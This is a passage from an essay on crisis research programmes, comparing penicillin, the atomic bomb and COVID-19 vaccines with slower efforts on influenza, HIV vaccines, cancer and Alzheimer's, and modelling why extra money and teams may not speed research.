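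It is hard to say how much each piece of earlier science mattered. CureVac, a German company, used mRNA without Karikó and Weissman's modification, and its vaccine was only about 48% effective in its main trial in 2021. This suggests that the modification helped, although CureVac also used a low dose and faced newer variants. AstraZeneca's vaccine worked without the stabilised spike, but it used a harmless virus as its carrier, which the Oxford team had already tried in a MERS vaccine. Developers could do without some of these advances, but the successful ones all adapted earlier work.

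In January 2020, nobody knew whether an mRNA vaccine would protect people from the new coronavirus. Regulators had never licensed an mRNA vaccine, and no company had made one at close to the necessary scale. Tens of thousands of volunteers took part in the final trials. Manufacturers had to expand production of the fatty particles that carry the mRNA from laboratory amounts to enough for hundreds of millions of doses. Distribution went worse than the science. Operation Warp Speed had aimed to deliver hundreds of millions of doses by the end of 2020, but only about three million Americans had received one by then.

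### What urgency added

| Programme | Enabling discovery | Moment of urgency | Usable result | Urgency to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1928: effect of the mould | June 1941: Florey seeks American help | June 1944: enough for the armed forces | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | Winter 1938–39: fission | December 1941: all-out effort begins | July 1945: Trinity test | 3 years 7 months |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 2005: modified mRNA; 2017: stable spike | January 2020: sequence published | December 2020: first authorisations | 11 months |

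Some of these dates are debatable. Szilard and Einstein thought the bomb was urgent in 1939, and counting from then, it took six years. People can also easily trace any invention back to some earlier enabling discovery, so finding one proves little. A better test is whether anyone could describe a workable approach when the emergency began. Florey could in 1941, and so could Moderna and the NIH in January 2020. The bomb passes less clearly, because by late 1941 physicists could list several ways to obtain fissile material but had the wrong design for the plutonium bomb.

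Bush drew a similar conclusion about medicine, writing that the wartime advances were possible only because of "a large backlog of scientific data" from before the war. He was arguing for government funding of basic research, and Gross and Sampat advise caution with accounts by people who had a policy to promote. But Sampat's wartime cases support his conclusion. Scientists had isolated the influenza virus and learned to grow it before the war, and within two years of starting work the medical committee's programme had produced 10 million doses of vaccine for the Army. The same agency's wartime efforts against anthrax suffered from a lack of earlier basic research.

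The committee's malaria programme is harder to classify, because urgency solved the problem by prompting research on an existing drug. The programme took over a fifth of the medical budget and examined more than 14,000 compounds in search of something better than atabrine, a German drug that American soldiers disliked for its side effects. The best new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the war. The Army ended up using atabrine, because the research had also shown how to dose it and that it was fairly safe. Malaria cases fell sharply in 1944.

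Urgency still mattered, because the emergencies supplied things that earlier research had lacked. Penicillin had gone largely undeveloped for a decade after Fleming described it, and modified mRNA had existed for 15 years without yielding a licensed vaccine.

One factor was money. By April 2021 the agency that funded most of Warp Speed had signed COVID-19 contracts worth $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. That is a huge sum for medical research, but one estimate put the pandemic's total cost to the United States at $16 trillion. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) argues that spending too much on research in a crisis usually costs far less than spending too little.

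Urgency justifies some waste that would look reckless in normal times. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for methods of making atomic bomb material that it later abandoned, and Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine doses that it would have had to throw away if the trials had failed. Backing several approaches helps most when they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. It can also discourage investment in any one of them. Some firms reportedly hesitated to build plants for natural penicillin because chemists might find a way to synthesise the drug at any moment and make those plants obsolete.

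Coordination mattered in practical ways. The OSRD's medical committee shared out scarce penicillin among the doctors testing it, collected their reports and helped firms get permission to cooperate without breaking antitrust law. Other agencies found building materials and equipment for the factories. In all three programmes, people began preparing for mass production before the research had ended, so months or years of construction overlapped with the research.

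Crash programmes may also leave less knowledge and fewer trained people for the next emergency. Time magazine's report on Bush's plan relayed his warning that the war had used up the country's backlog of basic knowledge. Bush estimated that the war had left the country about 150,000 science and technology graduates short, and that the shortage of people with advanced degrees would reach about 17,000 by 1955.

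### Limits of the wartime model

Politicians have called for a new Manhattan Project against cancer, climate change and COVID-19. Gross and Sampat think this is often the wrong comparison, because the Manhattan Project had one technical goal and one customer, which could order its people to use the result. For crises that raise many problems at once, they prefer the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) as a model, but they note that it also worked mainly for the armed forces. New energy technology has to suit countless firms and households around the world, many of which have money tied up in the old kind, and countries would have to coordinate on a scale that the wartime Allies never attempted.

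The pandemic showed how narrow a successful programme can be. In a post for the London School of Economics, Gross and Sampat point out that no equivalent of Operation Warp Speed existed for treatments, diagnostic tests, contact tracing or safety in schools and workplaces. Nobody was identifying the main questions, assigning them to researchers and sorting good evidence from bad. Many groups tested the same drug, hydroxychloroquine, often in trials too small to be conclusive, while other questions went unstudied.

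That criticism needs some qualification, because the NIH did run a programme to speed up diagnostic tests and another to coordinate trials of treatments and vaccines, and Warp Speed's main funder put roughly a quarter of its spending into things other than vaccines. But these efforts were smaller, and the NIH was slow to change direction because it usually relies on scientists to propose their own projects, which panels of experts then review. The OSRD had the advantage of being new, with few rules and direct access to the president. Some of its speed also came from practices that nobody should copy, such as testing treatments on prisoners and people in institutions.

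Every part of the emergency involved the same disease and the same deadline, but people did best with vaccines, where the science was well advanced and a government was ready to buy the result.

These three programmes are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often crash programmes succeed. Gross and Sampat's *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* ends with a list of open questions, including whether any crisis research programmes have failed and what people could learn from them.

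## Urgent problems that stayed unsolved for decades

Influenza in 1918, HIV, cancer and Alzheimer's disease all alarmed the public and attracted capable researchers, but none was solved as quickly as people hoped. Like the three crash programmes, these cases are famous for how they turned out, so they cannot show how often urgency leads to a solution. Comparing the cases can still help explain which problems remain unsolved despite urgency.

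### Influenza and the wrong organism

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed tens of millions of people. Influenza is caused by a virus, but when the pandemic began, many doctors thought the cause was a bacillus. Richard Pfeiffer, a bacteriologist in Berlin, had found it in patients and announced in 1892 that it caused the disease. The historian Alfred Crosby called Pfeiffer's bacillus "an authoritative road sign pointing in the wrong direction", as *‘A Most Protean Disease’* recounts.

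No single agency funded or directed the American search for an influenza vaccine. Universities, private doctors and city laboratories made their own from killed bacteria, producing many hundreds of thousands of doses and perhaps more than a million, according to History of Vaccines' *The 1918-19 Spanish Influenza Pandemic and Vaccine Development*. An October 1918 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, excerpted in *Serums and Vaccines in Influenza* (1919), warned that there was no basis for promising protection. Yet most researchers who published trials that year concluded that the vaccine they had tested worked. *The influenza of 1918* explains that they struggled to find a proper comparison group and did not know how many people had already been exposed to the virus without falling ill.

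Researchers soon noticed that the bacillus was missing from many patients, and by late 1918 they had largely stopped believing it caused influenza. Manufacturers turned to vaccines made from several bacteria. In *The Efficiency of Bacterial Vaccines on Mortality during the ‘Spanish’ Influenza Pandemic*, Roth (2023) argues that these vaccines saved lives, because most victims died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the influenza. Among 13,000 patients in New South Wales hospitals, 16.5% of the unvaccinated died, compared with 10.7% of those who had received at least one dose.

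But the hospitals had not assigned the vaccine at random, so the vaccinated patients may have been healthier or come in sooner. George McCoy of the US Public Health Service tested one of the leading mixtures in a single asylum, where everyone faced a similar risk, and judged it a failure. A 2009 reanalysis of the old trials found that the same mixture did protect people. The vaccines may have prevented some deaths but could not prevent influenza.

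The right idea about the cause of influenza was available, since by 1906 researchers had linked 18 other diseases to agents small enough to pass through filters that trap bacteria. In February 1919 a British Army team reported that it had grown such an agent from influenza patients. Another scientist then found bacteria in the team's samples, and two of the team's three members conceded that they had not proved their claim. The scientist who found the bacteria thought that wartime haste had probably caused the errors.

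Richard Shope isolated an influenza virus from pigs in 1931, and Wilson Smith, Christopher Andrewes and Patrick Laidlaw isolated the human virus in 1933, according to *Vaccines Through Centuries*. In 1942–43, researchers deliberately exposed volunteers to influenza, and 10 of the 28 unvaccinated volunteers fell ill, compared with 1 of the 44 vaccinated volunteers, according to *The Future of Flu*. American regulators licensed a vaccine for civilians in 1945, 27 years after the 1918 pandemic began but only 12 years after the human virus was isolated.

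Even that was a partial solution. By 1947 the virus had changed, and a study of the same vaccine found no benefit, as *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* describes. Manufacturers still have to update influenza vaccines regularly, and researchers are still looking for a universal one.

### The search for an HIV vaccine

Doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981, and within three years scientists had found the virus that causes it, now called HIV. On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced the discovery and said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years" (quoted in McGinnis 1984). Her department's *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984) said more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready" for clinical testing within two years. According to MIT Technology Review, the science journalist Judith Randal expressed doubts in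 the magazine at the time.

Heckler had forecast only that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing, and she was off by about a year, since American researchers began injecting volunteers with a candidate in 1987. But the first trials large enough to show whether a vaccine prevented infection did not produce results until 2003, and as of late 2026 nobody has a vaccine good enough to license.

Money was not obviously lacking. The yearly totals in the Resource Tracking for HIV Prevention Research & Development Working Group's *HIV Prevention Research & Development Investments 2021* (2023) add up to about $17 billion for vaccine research between 2000 and 2021. That is nearly twice what the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development spent on all its projects, in 2022 prices. More than 40,000 people took part in the main trials, which Warren and Hannah (2023), in *Show Us The Money*,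 list and Shim, Rogowski and Venketaraman (2025), in *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research*, review in detail:

| Trial and year of result | Participants | Type of vaccine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 and VAX003, 2003 | 5,417 and 2,546 | A protein from the virus's surface | No effect |
| STEP, 2007 | About 3,000 | A cold virus carrying genes for HIV's inner proteins | 24 infections with vaccine, 21 with placebo |
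| RV144, 2009 | 16,402 | A bird virus carrying HIV genes, then surface protein | 51 infections with vaccine, 74 with placebo |
| HVTN 505, 2013 | 2,504 | DNA, then a cold virus carrying HIV genes | 41 infections with vaccine, 30 with placebo |
| HVTN 702, 2020 | 5,404 | RV144's approach, adapted for southern Africa | No effect |
| Imbokodo, 2021 | 2,636 | Proteins that combine pieces of many strains | 14% fewer infections, within the range of chance |
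| Mosaico, 2023 | About 3,900 | Similar to Imbokodo | No effect |

Vaccines usually work by imitating an infection that many people's immune systems can defeat, but researchers have almost no natural recoveries from HIV to imitate. The enzyme that copies the virus's genes does not correct its mistakes, so HIV varies enormously, even within one patient, and an antibody that blocks one strain often misses the next. The immune system also tends to attack the most conspicuous parts of the virus, which vary most freely. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) likens these parts to decoys. Sugar molecules cover many of the parts that HIV cannot easily change, and others are exposed only briefly.

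HIV also infects the helper T cells that coordinate the immune response, and it inserts its genes into long-lived cells, where it can lie dormant for years. An HIV vaccine has to stop the virus before it establishes itself, because the body can almost never get rid of it afterwards, whereas an influenza vaccine is still useful if it only makes the illness milder.

Developers modelled the earliest HIV vaccine candidates on the hepatitis B vaccine, which trains the immune system with a single protein from the virus's surface. Interia's *Prace nad szczepionką na HIV przyspieszają. Niemcy odkryli potężne przeciwciało*, a Polish news report from November 2026, attributes the candidates' failure to how fast HIV mutates. Like the Norse settlers in Iceland, who farmed the land as if it were Norway, the developers relied on the solution to a problem that looked similar but differed in the feature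 that mattered most.

Researchers then tried to provoke T cells that kill infected cells. In the STEP trial, the vaccine produced strong T-cell responses but no protection. It may have raised the risk of HIV infection for uncircumcised men who had already been exposed to the cold virus that the vaccine used to carry HIV genes.

RV144, in Thailand, is the only HIV vaccine trial to have shown a statistically significant benefit, a 31.2% reduction in infections. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 52.1%, so the true effect may have been very small. Researchers redesigned the vaccine for southern Africa, added booster shots and replaced the adjuvant, the ingredient that strengthens the immune response, with one that had produced more antibodies in an early trial. The new version did not reduce infections when it was tested in the HVTN 702 trial. In Thailand, everyone who received the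 vaccine had made antibodies to the part of the virus that analysts linked to protection, but only about 67% of those who received the new version did. Shim and colleagues think the new adjuvant was partly to blame, although the participants and the local strains also differed. It is equally possible that the Thai vaccine had never worked very well.

Animal tests were also a poor guide to results in people. The Imbokodo approach gave monkeys 67% protection against a related virus but had no clear effect in women.

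A few people with HIV eventually make broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains. Scientists tested whether giving people such antibodies directly would prevent infection. One of them, VRC01, was about 75% effective against the strains most sensitive to it, but only about 30% of circulating strains were that sensitive, and it did not significantly reduce infections overall. CAPRISA, a South African research centre, spent 22 years working towards a trial that combined two antibodies. The trial enrolled 1,023 young women in South Africa and Zambia, and there were 22 infections among those who received the antibodies and 17 among those who received a placebo (CAPRISA, 2026). In 25 of the 39 infections, the virus was resistant to both antibodies.

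Current research aims to train the immune system to make such antibodies. A first injection activates the rare cells that could one day produce them, and later injections guide those cells through several stages of development. Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* describes a monkey study from June 2026 in which 44% of the animals had neutralising antibodies in their blood. One animal reached a level that should protect against infection, though the researchers did not test this by exposing it to the virus. No one has tested the full series in people.

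Experts disagree about how close these results bring us to a vaccine. Mark Feinberg, who runs the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, says an effective vaccine is on the horizon. Kumwenda (2026), in *The State of HIV Prevention*, is encouraged by the same research but says none of it means a vaccine is imminent. Her caution is easier to defend because vaccines that got much further in human testing have failed.

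### Controlling HIV with drugs

The search for treatments went far better. The first drug, AZT, reached patients in 1987, partly because chemists had made it in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. By itself it helped only temporarily, because HIV soon became resistant. In 1996 doctors began to combine three drugs. The virus can become resistant to one of them, but it is very unlikely to become resistant to all three at once. Deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997.

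These antiretroviral drugs work where vaccines have failed because they block the enzymes HIV needs to multiply and do not depend on the immune system recognising the virus. They are also much easier to test. Doctors can measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood and learn within weeks whether a drug is working, whereas a vaccine trial has to follow thousands of healthy people for years.

The same kind of drug can prevent infection. Lenacapavir, which American regulators approved for prevention in 2025, is injected only twice a year. None of the 2,134 young women who received it in its main African trial caught HIV, and Kumwenda reports no infections among those who took it in the follow-up study either. For someone who keeps up the injections, it does most of what people wanted from a vaccine. Treatment is becoming simpler too. *Weekly oral pill keeps HIV suppressed as well as daily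 treatment* (aidsmap, 2026) reports that a weekly pill controlled the virus as well as daily pills in two large trials.

None of this has ended the epidemic. About 630,000 people died of AIDS in 2024, because the drugs work only for people who can get them and keep taking them. The success of preventive drugs has also made a vaccine harder to test. Researchers in the Mosaico vaccine trial had to offer these drugs to participants, which reduced the number of infections they could learn from.

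### Cancer after 1971

In December 1969 campaigners took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer, and suggesting 1976, the country's 200th birthday, as a target. In January 1971 Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and put men on the moon, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act. The Act authorised about $1.6 billion over three years but set no date for a cure. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1976, before adjusting for inflation, and now exceeds $7 billion.

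Some scientists objected to the comparison with the moon landings. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, said that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity. He had a point, because nobody then knew how a normal cell becomes cancerous. Many researchers suspected viruses, and the institute ran a large programme to find them. In 1976 Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and colleagues reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. Viruses do cause some human cancers, but most arise when a person's own genes are damaged, and the damage differs from one tumour to the next. A drug that kills cancer cells therefore often harms healthy ones too, and cancer cells that survive it can regrow into a resistant tumour.

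Adjusted for the ageing of the population, the US cancer death rate rose from about 199 deaths per 100,000 people in the early 1970s to 215 in 1991. It has since dropped by 34%, preventing about 4.8 million deaths, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). The rate is now nearly 30% lower than when Nixon signed the National Cancer Act.

It is hard to say how much of that decline is due to the Act. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes it largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, so the search for a cure contributed little to the fall in smoking.

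Treatment has improved, though. About 70% of cancer patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from half in the mid-1970s. Early detection can inflate such figures, because doctors start counting sooner even when the patient dies no later. But it is less likely to explain why five-year survival has doubled since the mid-1990s, from 17% to 35%, among people whose cancer had already spread when doctors found it. Survival rose from 32% to 62% for myeloma, a blood cancer, and from 7% to 22% for liver cancer. The most common childhood leukaemia used to kill nearly every child who had it, but doctors can now cure most cases.

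Cancer will still kill an estimated 626,140 Americans in 2026. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* reports that cancer deaths worldwide rose by 74.3% between 1990 and 2023, while the age-adjusted death rate fell by 23.9%. The adjusted rate is the better measure of medical progress because populations have grown and aged. But even the adjusted rate rose by 16.6% in lower-middle-income countries.

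Some of the money also helped with AIDS, because the methods that scientists had developed to hunt for cancer viruses helped them find HIV. When Heckler announced the cause of AIDS, she wrongly called it a variant of a known human cancer virus.

### The 2025 goal for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, gradually destroys memory and thinking. In 2011, the United States passed a law requiring a national plan for the disease, and it released the plan the following year. The plan's main research goal was to "prevent or effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025". *Drug development in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of progress towards that goal, notes that politicians set the deadline and may not have based it on the science or on how long drugs take to develop.

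Congress raised annual National Institutes of Health spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias from roughly half a billion dollars in 2011 to more than $3.5 billion by 2023, and drug companies spent billions more. Earlier drug trials had a dismal record. Of 244 compounds that entered trials between 2002 and 2012, regulators approved one, and it only eased symptoms.

Researchers still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's. The leading theory is that the cause is amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in the brain. Amyloid can build up for 20 years before anyone notices symptoms, so patients may enter trials when much of the damage is already permanent. Mice do not naturally get Alzheimer's, so researchers test drugs on genetically altered mice, but many drugs that helped these mice did not help people.

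Three antibodies that clear amyloid reached the American market before the deadline. Regulators approved aducanumab in 2021 on disputed evidence, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Lecanemab followed in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. The main lecanemab trial followed 1,795 people with early disease for 18 months and rated them on an 18-point scale, where higher scores mean greater impairment. Patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points and patients on placebo by 1.66. The difference of 0.45 points is a 27% slower decline. If decline is steady, the placebo group would have worsened by 1.21 points after about 13 months, so the drug delayed decline by about five months. Donanemab's effect on the same scale was somewhat larger, at about 0.7 points.

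Whether this is "effective" treatment is disputed. A common estimate is that a doctor would notice a change in a patient only once it reached one or two points. Defenders of the drugs reply that this threshold was meant for individuals, not for the average difference between two groups, and that the benefit may grow with longer use. The drugs also have risks. In the lecanemab trial, scans found brain swelling in 12.6% of treated patients, mostly without symptoms, compared with 1.7% on placebo. The trials support the view that amyloid contributes to the disease. But patients kept declining even after the drugs had removed most of the amyloid, so either something else also matters or the treatment came too late.

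By any ordinary reading, the United States missed its goal. Congress had already extended the plan's expiry date from 2025 to 2035 (Pollack, 2025, *Case Study*). The most encouraging trend has little to do with the plan. In Europe and North America, the risk of dementia at any given age has fallen by about 13% per decade since the late 1980s, perhaps because of better education and better heart health.

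### Causes and precedents

Not knowing the cause could explain why these efforts failed for influenza in 1918, cancer in 1971 and Alzheimer's today, but it does not explain the lack of an HIV vaccine. Scientists knew the cause of AIDS before Heckler made her forecast, and they still have no vaccine 42 years later. Preventing a disease also does not always require fully understanding it. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in the 1790s without knowing what a virus was, and people can avoid many lung cancers by not smoking, whether or not anyone knows how smoke damages a cell.

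Having already solved a similar problem seems to matter at least as much. By 1918, doctors already had vaccines against two viral diseases, smallpox and rabies. Once researchers had isolated the influenza virus and could grow it in eggs, they could use the familiar method of killing a germ and injecting it. No such method worked for HIV, and no one had ever slowed a disease like Alzheimer's. Of these problems, HIV and Alzheimer's are the closest to novel, and urgent effort has made the least progress on them towards the original goal.

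Johnson & Johnson used the same carrier virus in its vaccines against COVID-19 and HIV, and tested both at about the same time. In January 2021 it reported that the COVID-19 vaccine had prevented about two-thirds of moderate to severe cases, and in August that the HIV vaccine had failed in the Imbokodo trial. The company, the technology and the urgency of the period were the same, so the difference probably lay in the viruses. Most people recover from COVID-19, so developers could learn from them what kind of immune response to aim for.

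But people can tell only in hindsight which solved problems were similar enough to a new one for the same method to work. In 1984, hepatitis B looked like a reasonable model for HIV. Anyone facing a new problem can make the same mistake, so its resemblance to a solved problem is weaker evidence than it seems until someone has tested the method.

### Whether partial solutions count

A defender of the urgency thesis can fairly point out that three of the four diseases are now much less deadly for people with good medical care. For HIV, researchers found another way to get most of what they wanted from a vaccine, so the missing vaccine doesn't prove that urgency achieved nothing. A problem with several possible solutions is more likely to be solved than progress on any one of them would suggest.

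The reply can also be applied too broadly, because most problems that people work on for 50 years improve somewhat. It is more informative to set the goal and the date in advance, then record separately whether people met the goal and how much harm they prevented. The HIV vaccine effort and the Alzheimer's plan missed their goals, as did the campaigners who hoped to cure cancer by 1976. Measured by harm prevented, HIV treatment is a major success, cancer research and prevention a substantial one, and the Alzheimer's drugs a small one so far.

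These results contradict the claim that urgency always produces a solution, but are consistent with the claim that it improves the odds. Whether they support the claim that urgency usually produces a solution depends on how long people can wait. Effective treatment for HIV came about 12 years after the discovery of the virus, and the American cancer death rate started falling 20 years after the Act. The 1918 pandemic ended more than a decade before anyone isolated the human virus. AIDS has killed about 44 million people, most of them after doctors had learned to control it.

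## Why more money and people may not bring a solution sooner

Between 2000 and 2021, funders spent about $17 billion on HIV vaccine research, and there is still no vaccine. HIV is unusually difficult to vaccinate against, but research of any kind tends to speed up by less than its budget grows. Newcomers lack expertise, separate teams often make the same mistake, some steps have to wait for others, and people in a hurry may run studies that can't answer the question.

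### The cost of changing fields

A government can double the money for a problem in a single budget, but many of the people who then start on the problem will have been working on something else. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) examined how such people's work turns out. For 25.8 million papers, the study compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited before. It scored each paper's pivot from 0, for an identical mix of journals, to 1, for no journals in common. It then counted how many papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year.

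Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% reached that level, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The pandemic led to unusually large pivots, with a median of 0.82 for COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for others. The penalty also appeared among the COVID-19 papers.

These figures probably overstate how much worse people become when they change subject. Citations measure reception as well as quality, and readers may overlook good work by someone they have never heard of. Researchers who pivot may also differ from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the penalty was smaller but did not disappear, so differences between researchers explain part of the gap.

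Recruiting students may not avoid the problem, even though they have little expertise to leave behind. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get in, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission. That disadvantage may be fairly easy to reduce, since introducing a student to someone in the new discipline takes much less effort than retraining.

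In the PhD study, students who changed discipline were no more likely than others to produce work of exceptional impact. If they had been, their low average would matter less, because one brilliant success might be enough in an emergency. There are famous exceptions, such as the nuclear physicists who led the wartime radar work, but they brought a great deal of relevant physics with them. A novel problem has no specialists, so everyone who works on it has to come from another field, and nobody knows in advance which field is the right one.

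### Many teams with the same idea

If no single team is likely to succeed, a funder can pay for several. Suppose that n teams each have a probability p of solving the problem, and that one team's failure has no bearing on another's. Each team fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. This is the best mathematical argument for the urgency thesis, because it shows that a group of projects can be very likely to produce a success even when each project will probably fail. The wartime research office relied on the same logic when it backed several ways of making bomb material.

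The result depends heavily on the teams being independent. Suppose that all ten share an assumption that has a 30% chance of being true, and that each team's 20% chance applies only if the assumption holds. The chance of success falls to 0.3 × 0.89, or about 27%. Adding 90 more teams that share the assumption would raise it to 30%, and no number of such teams could raise it further.

Some of that fall occurs because each team is now less likely to succeed, with a 6% chance overall. But if ten teams each had an independent 6% chance, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would succeed. The remaining drop, from 46% to 27%, occurs because all ten teams rely on the same assumption. If the funder instead backed two groups of five, each relying on a different assumption with a 30% chance of being true, the figure would be 36%.

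Research programmes often share assumptions. Many Alzheimer's drugs were different ways of attacking amyloid, so the companies developing them all depended on amyloid being the right target. Early in the pandemic, researchers saw that chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine could block the coronavirus in laboratory dishes and hoped the drugs would do the same in patients. By June 2020, 132 of the 562 randomised trials for COVID-19 were testing one or other of them, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*.

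Urgency can make duplication worse. A funder with little time will sensibly choose the approach that looks most promising, but if ten funders each do this, they may pay for the same work ten times. To avoid this, someone has to back the approach that looks third or fourth best.

The formula also gives less reason for hope when p is small. If each team has a 1% chance, ten independent teams have a chance of just under 10%, and it would take 161 of them to reach 80%. Each extra team will probably have a lower chance than the last, because a funder that has already hired the most relevant experts has to recruit people with less relevant expertise. For a novel problem, nobody has a sound basis for estimating p.

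### Work that has to happen in order

Researchers could not redesign the HIV vaccine tested in the RV144 trial until the trial's results came out in 2009. They then had to run early trials of the new version before they could start HVTN 702, the large trial that failed in 2020. Twice as many scientists might have shortened those 11 years, but they still could not have learned the results of RV144 before it finished.

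Research like this includes serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before, so extra people cannot shorten it. If a project needs s years of serial work, plus other work that would take one team w years and that n teams can divide equally, the total time is

T = s + w/n

With s = 10 and w = 40, one team needs 50 years and ten teams need 14. The project takes at least 10 years however many teams join. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run on many processors.

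Adding people can even slow a project down, because teams have to coordinate. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this statement, now called Brooks's law, was a great oversimplification. He reasoned that experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and that the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other grows much faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190.

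The last column of the table adds a modest cost for this, of 0.1 years for every team:

| Teams | Years without coordination costs | Years with coordination costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 40 | 11 | 15 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 20.4 |

With these invented numbers, the project finishes soonest with 20 teams, and 100 teams take as long as 4. A real funder would not know the best number and might keep hiring well past it.

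The model's weak point is that it treats s as fixed. Crash programmes have often cut serial time by overlapping steps, as when Operation Warp Speed paid for factories early and helped companies merge phases of testing. This works when people know what the next step will be and can accept losing the early work on it if the current step fails. Overlapping is much harder when the result of one step determines what the next should be, as with RV144. The length of some steps also depends on how fast a disease develops or an infection spreads, which money can do little to change. AI systems that serve as extra researchers could reduce s as well as w if they completed each step faster, but they would still have to wait for experiments to run.

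### The case for starting early

If a problem needs ten years of work that must be done in sequence, and it becomes urgent only eight years before a solution is needed, people who wait for that urgency will fail however much they spend. Several people who study risks to human survival have used this point to argue for early work, though they disagree about how much it proves.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave one strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less people know about its form, so early researchers may work on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. They may also do work that others would have done anyway, or that later tools would have made easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than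 a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Changing the direction of a large effort is easier before it has gone far. Skills last for the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting might yield a hundred hours of other people's work. Ord also lists "serial depth", the need for a long series of steps, but it is the item he is least certain of. The examples he knew from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough.

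The HIV trials suggest that in some fields it can be much longer. They also support Ord's point about nearsightedness, since the first vaccine developers started promptly but copied the hepatitis B vaccine, which proved to be the wrong model. Ord therefore advised concentrating in 2014 on choosing a direction and building capacity, and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades. This advice assumed that there would be decades left in which to do that research. The AI researchers in a survey he cites gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI.

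Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is a reason to act early. If a danger might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, many people will probably have worked on it by the later date and few by the earlier one. Extra work usually achieves less when many people have already contributed, so it matters most if the danger comes soon, and only people who start now can help in that case. This argument holds even if none of the work has to be done in sequence, but it assumes that early research is of some use, which nearsightedness puts in doubt.

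Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is pessimistic about alignment, relied more directly on serial time in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He distinguished alignment research that many people can do at once from research that has to be done in sequence. He argued that a project that brings powerful AI closer leaves less time for the sequential research, and that even a large amount of parallel research cannot make up for the loss. His argument is valid if alignment needs a long sequence of insights. Nobody has shown that it does, and people usually learn how many steps a problem had only after they have solved it.

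Some commenters on Ord's essay thought he had drawn too sharp a line between preparing for research and doing it. One pointed out that people learn things from concrete research that they couldn't learn from planning, and that a movement needs real work to attract good researchers. Ord had partly anticipated this, and accepted early research meant to find out which direction to take.

### Studies that could not answer the question

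People who start late are likely to rush. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that researchers planned or began 689 trials of ways to treat or prevent COVID-19 in the first 100 days of the pandemic, with a median target of 120 participants. Of these trials, 110 were for hydroxychloroquine and none were for social distancing.

A trial of 120 people can detect only a very large effect. Suppose 20% of hospital patients die and a drug would reduce this to 16%, which would save many thousands of lives in a pandemic. With 60 patients in each group, researchers should expect 12 deaths without the drug and nine or ten with it, and chance alone often produces a bigger gap than that. They would need about 2,900 patients in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

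Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, who helped lead Operation Warp Speed's work on treatments, assessed COVID-19 treatment trials worldwide for the US Food and Drug Administration. Woodcock (2021) wrote in *Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress* that the vast majority were not designed to produce information doctors could act on. Many were not randomised, many were too small, and many repeated one another. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul-Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System, Woodcock Says* quotes her estimate that only about 6% of trial arms (the separate groups of patients within trials) would yield usable data. PharmTech (2021) reports that 5% of studies were both randomised and large enough.

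Other reviewers were less severe. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* found that 29.9% of early trials were non-redundant, well designed and feasible. Its standards differed from the FDA's, and it counted only trials on one American register. By either measure, most of the research was unlikely to produce conclusive results.

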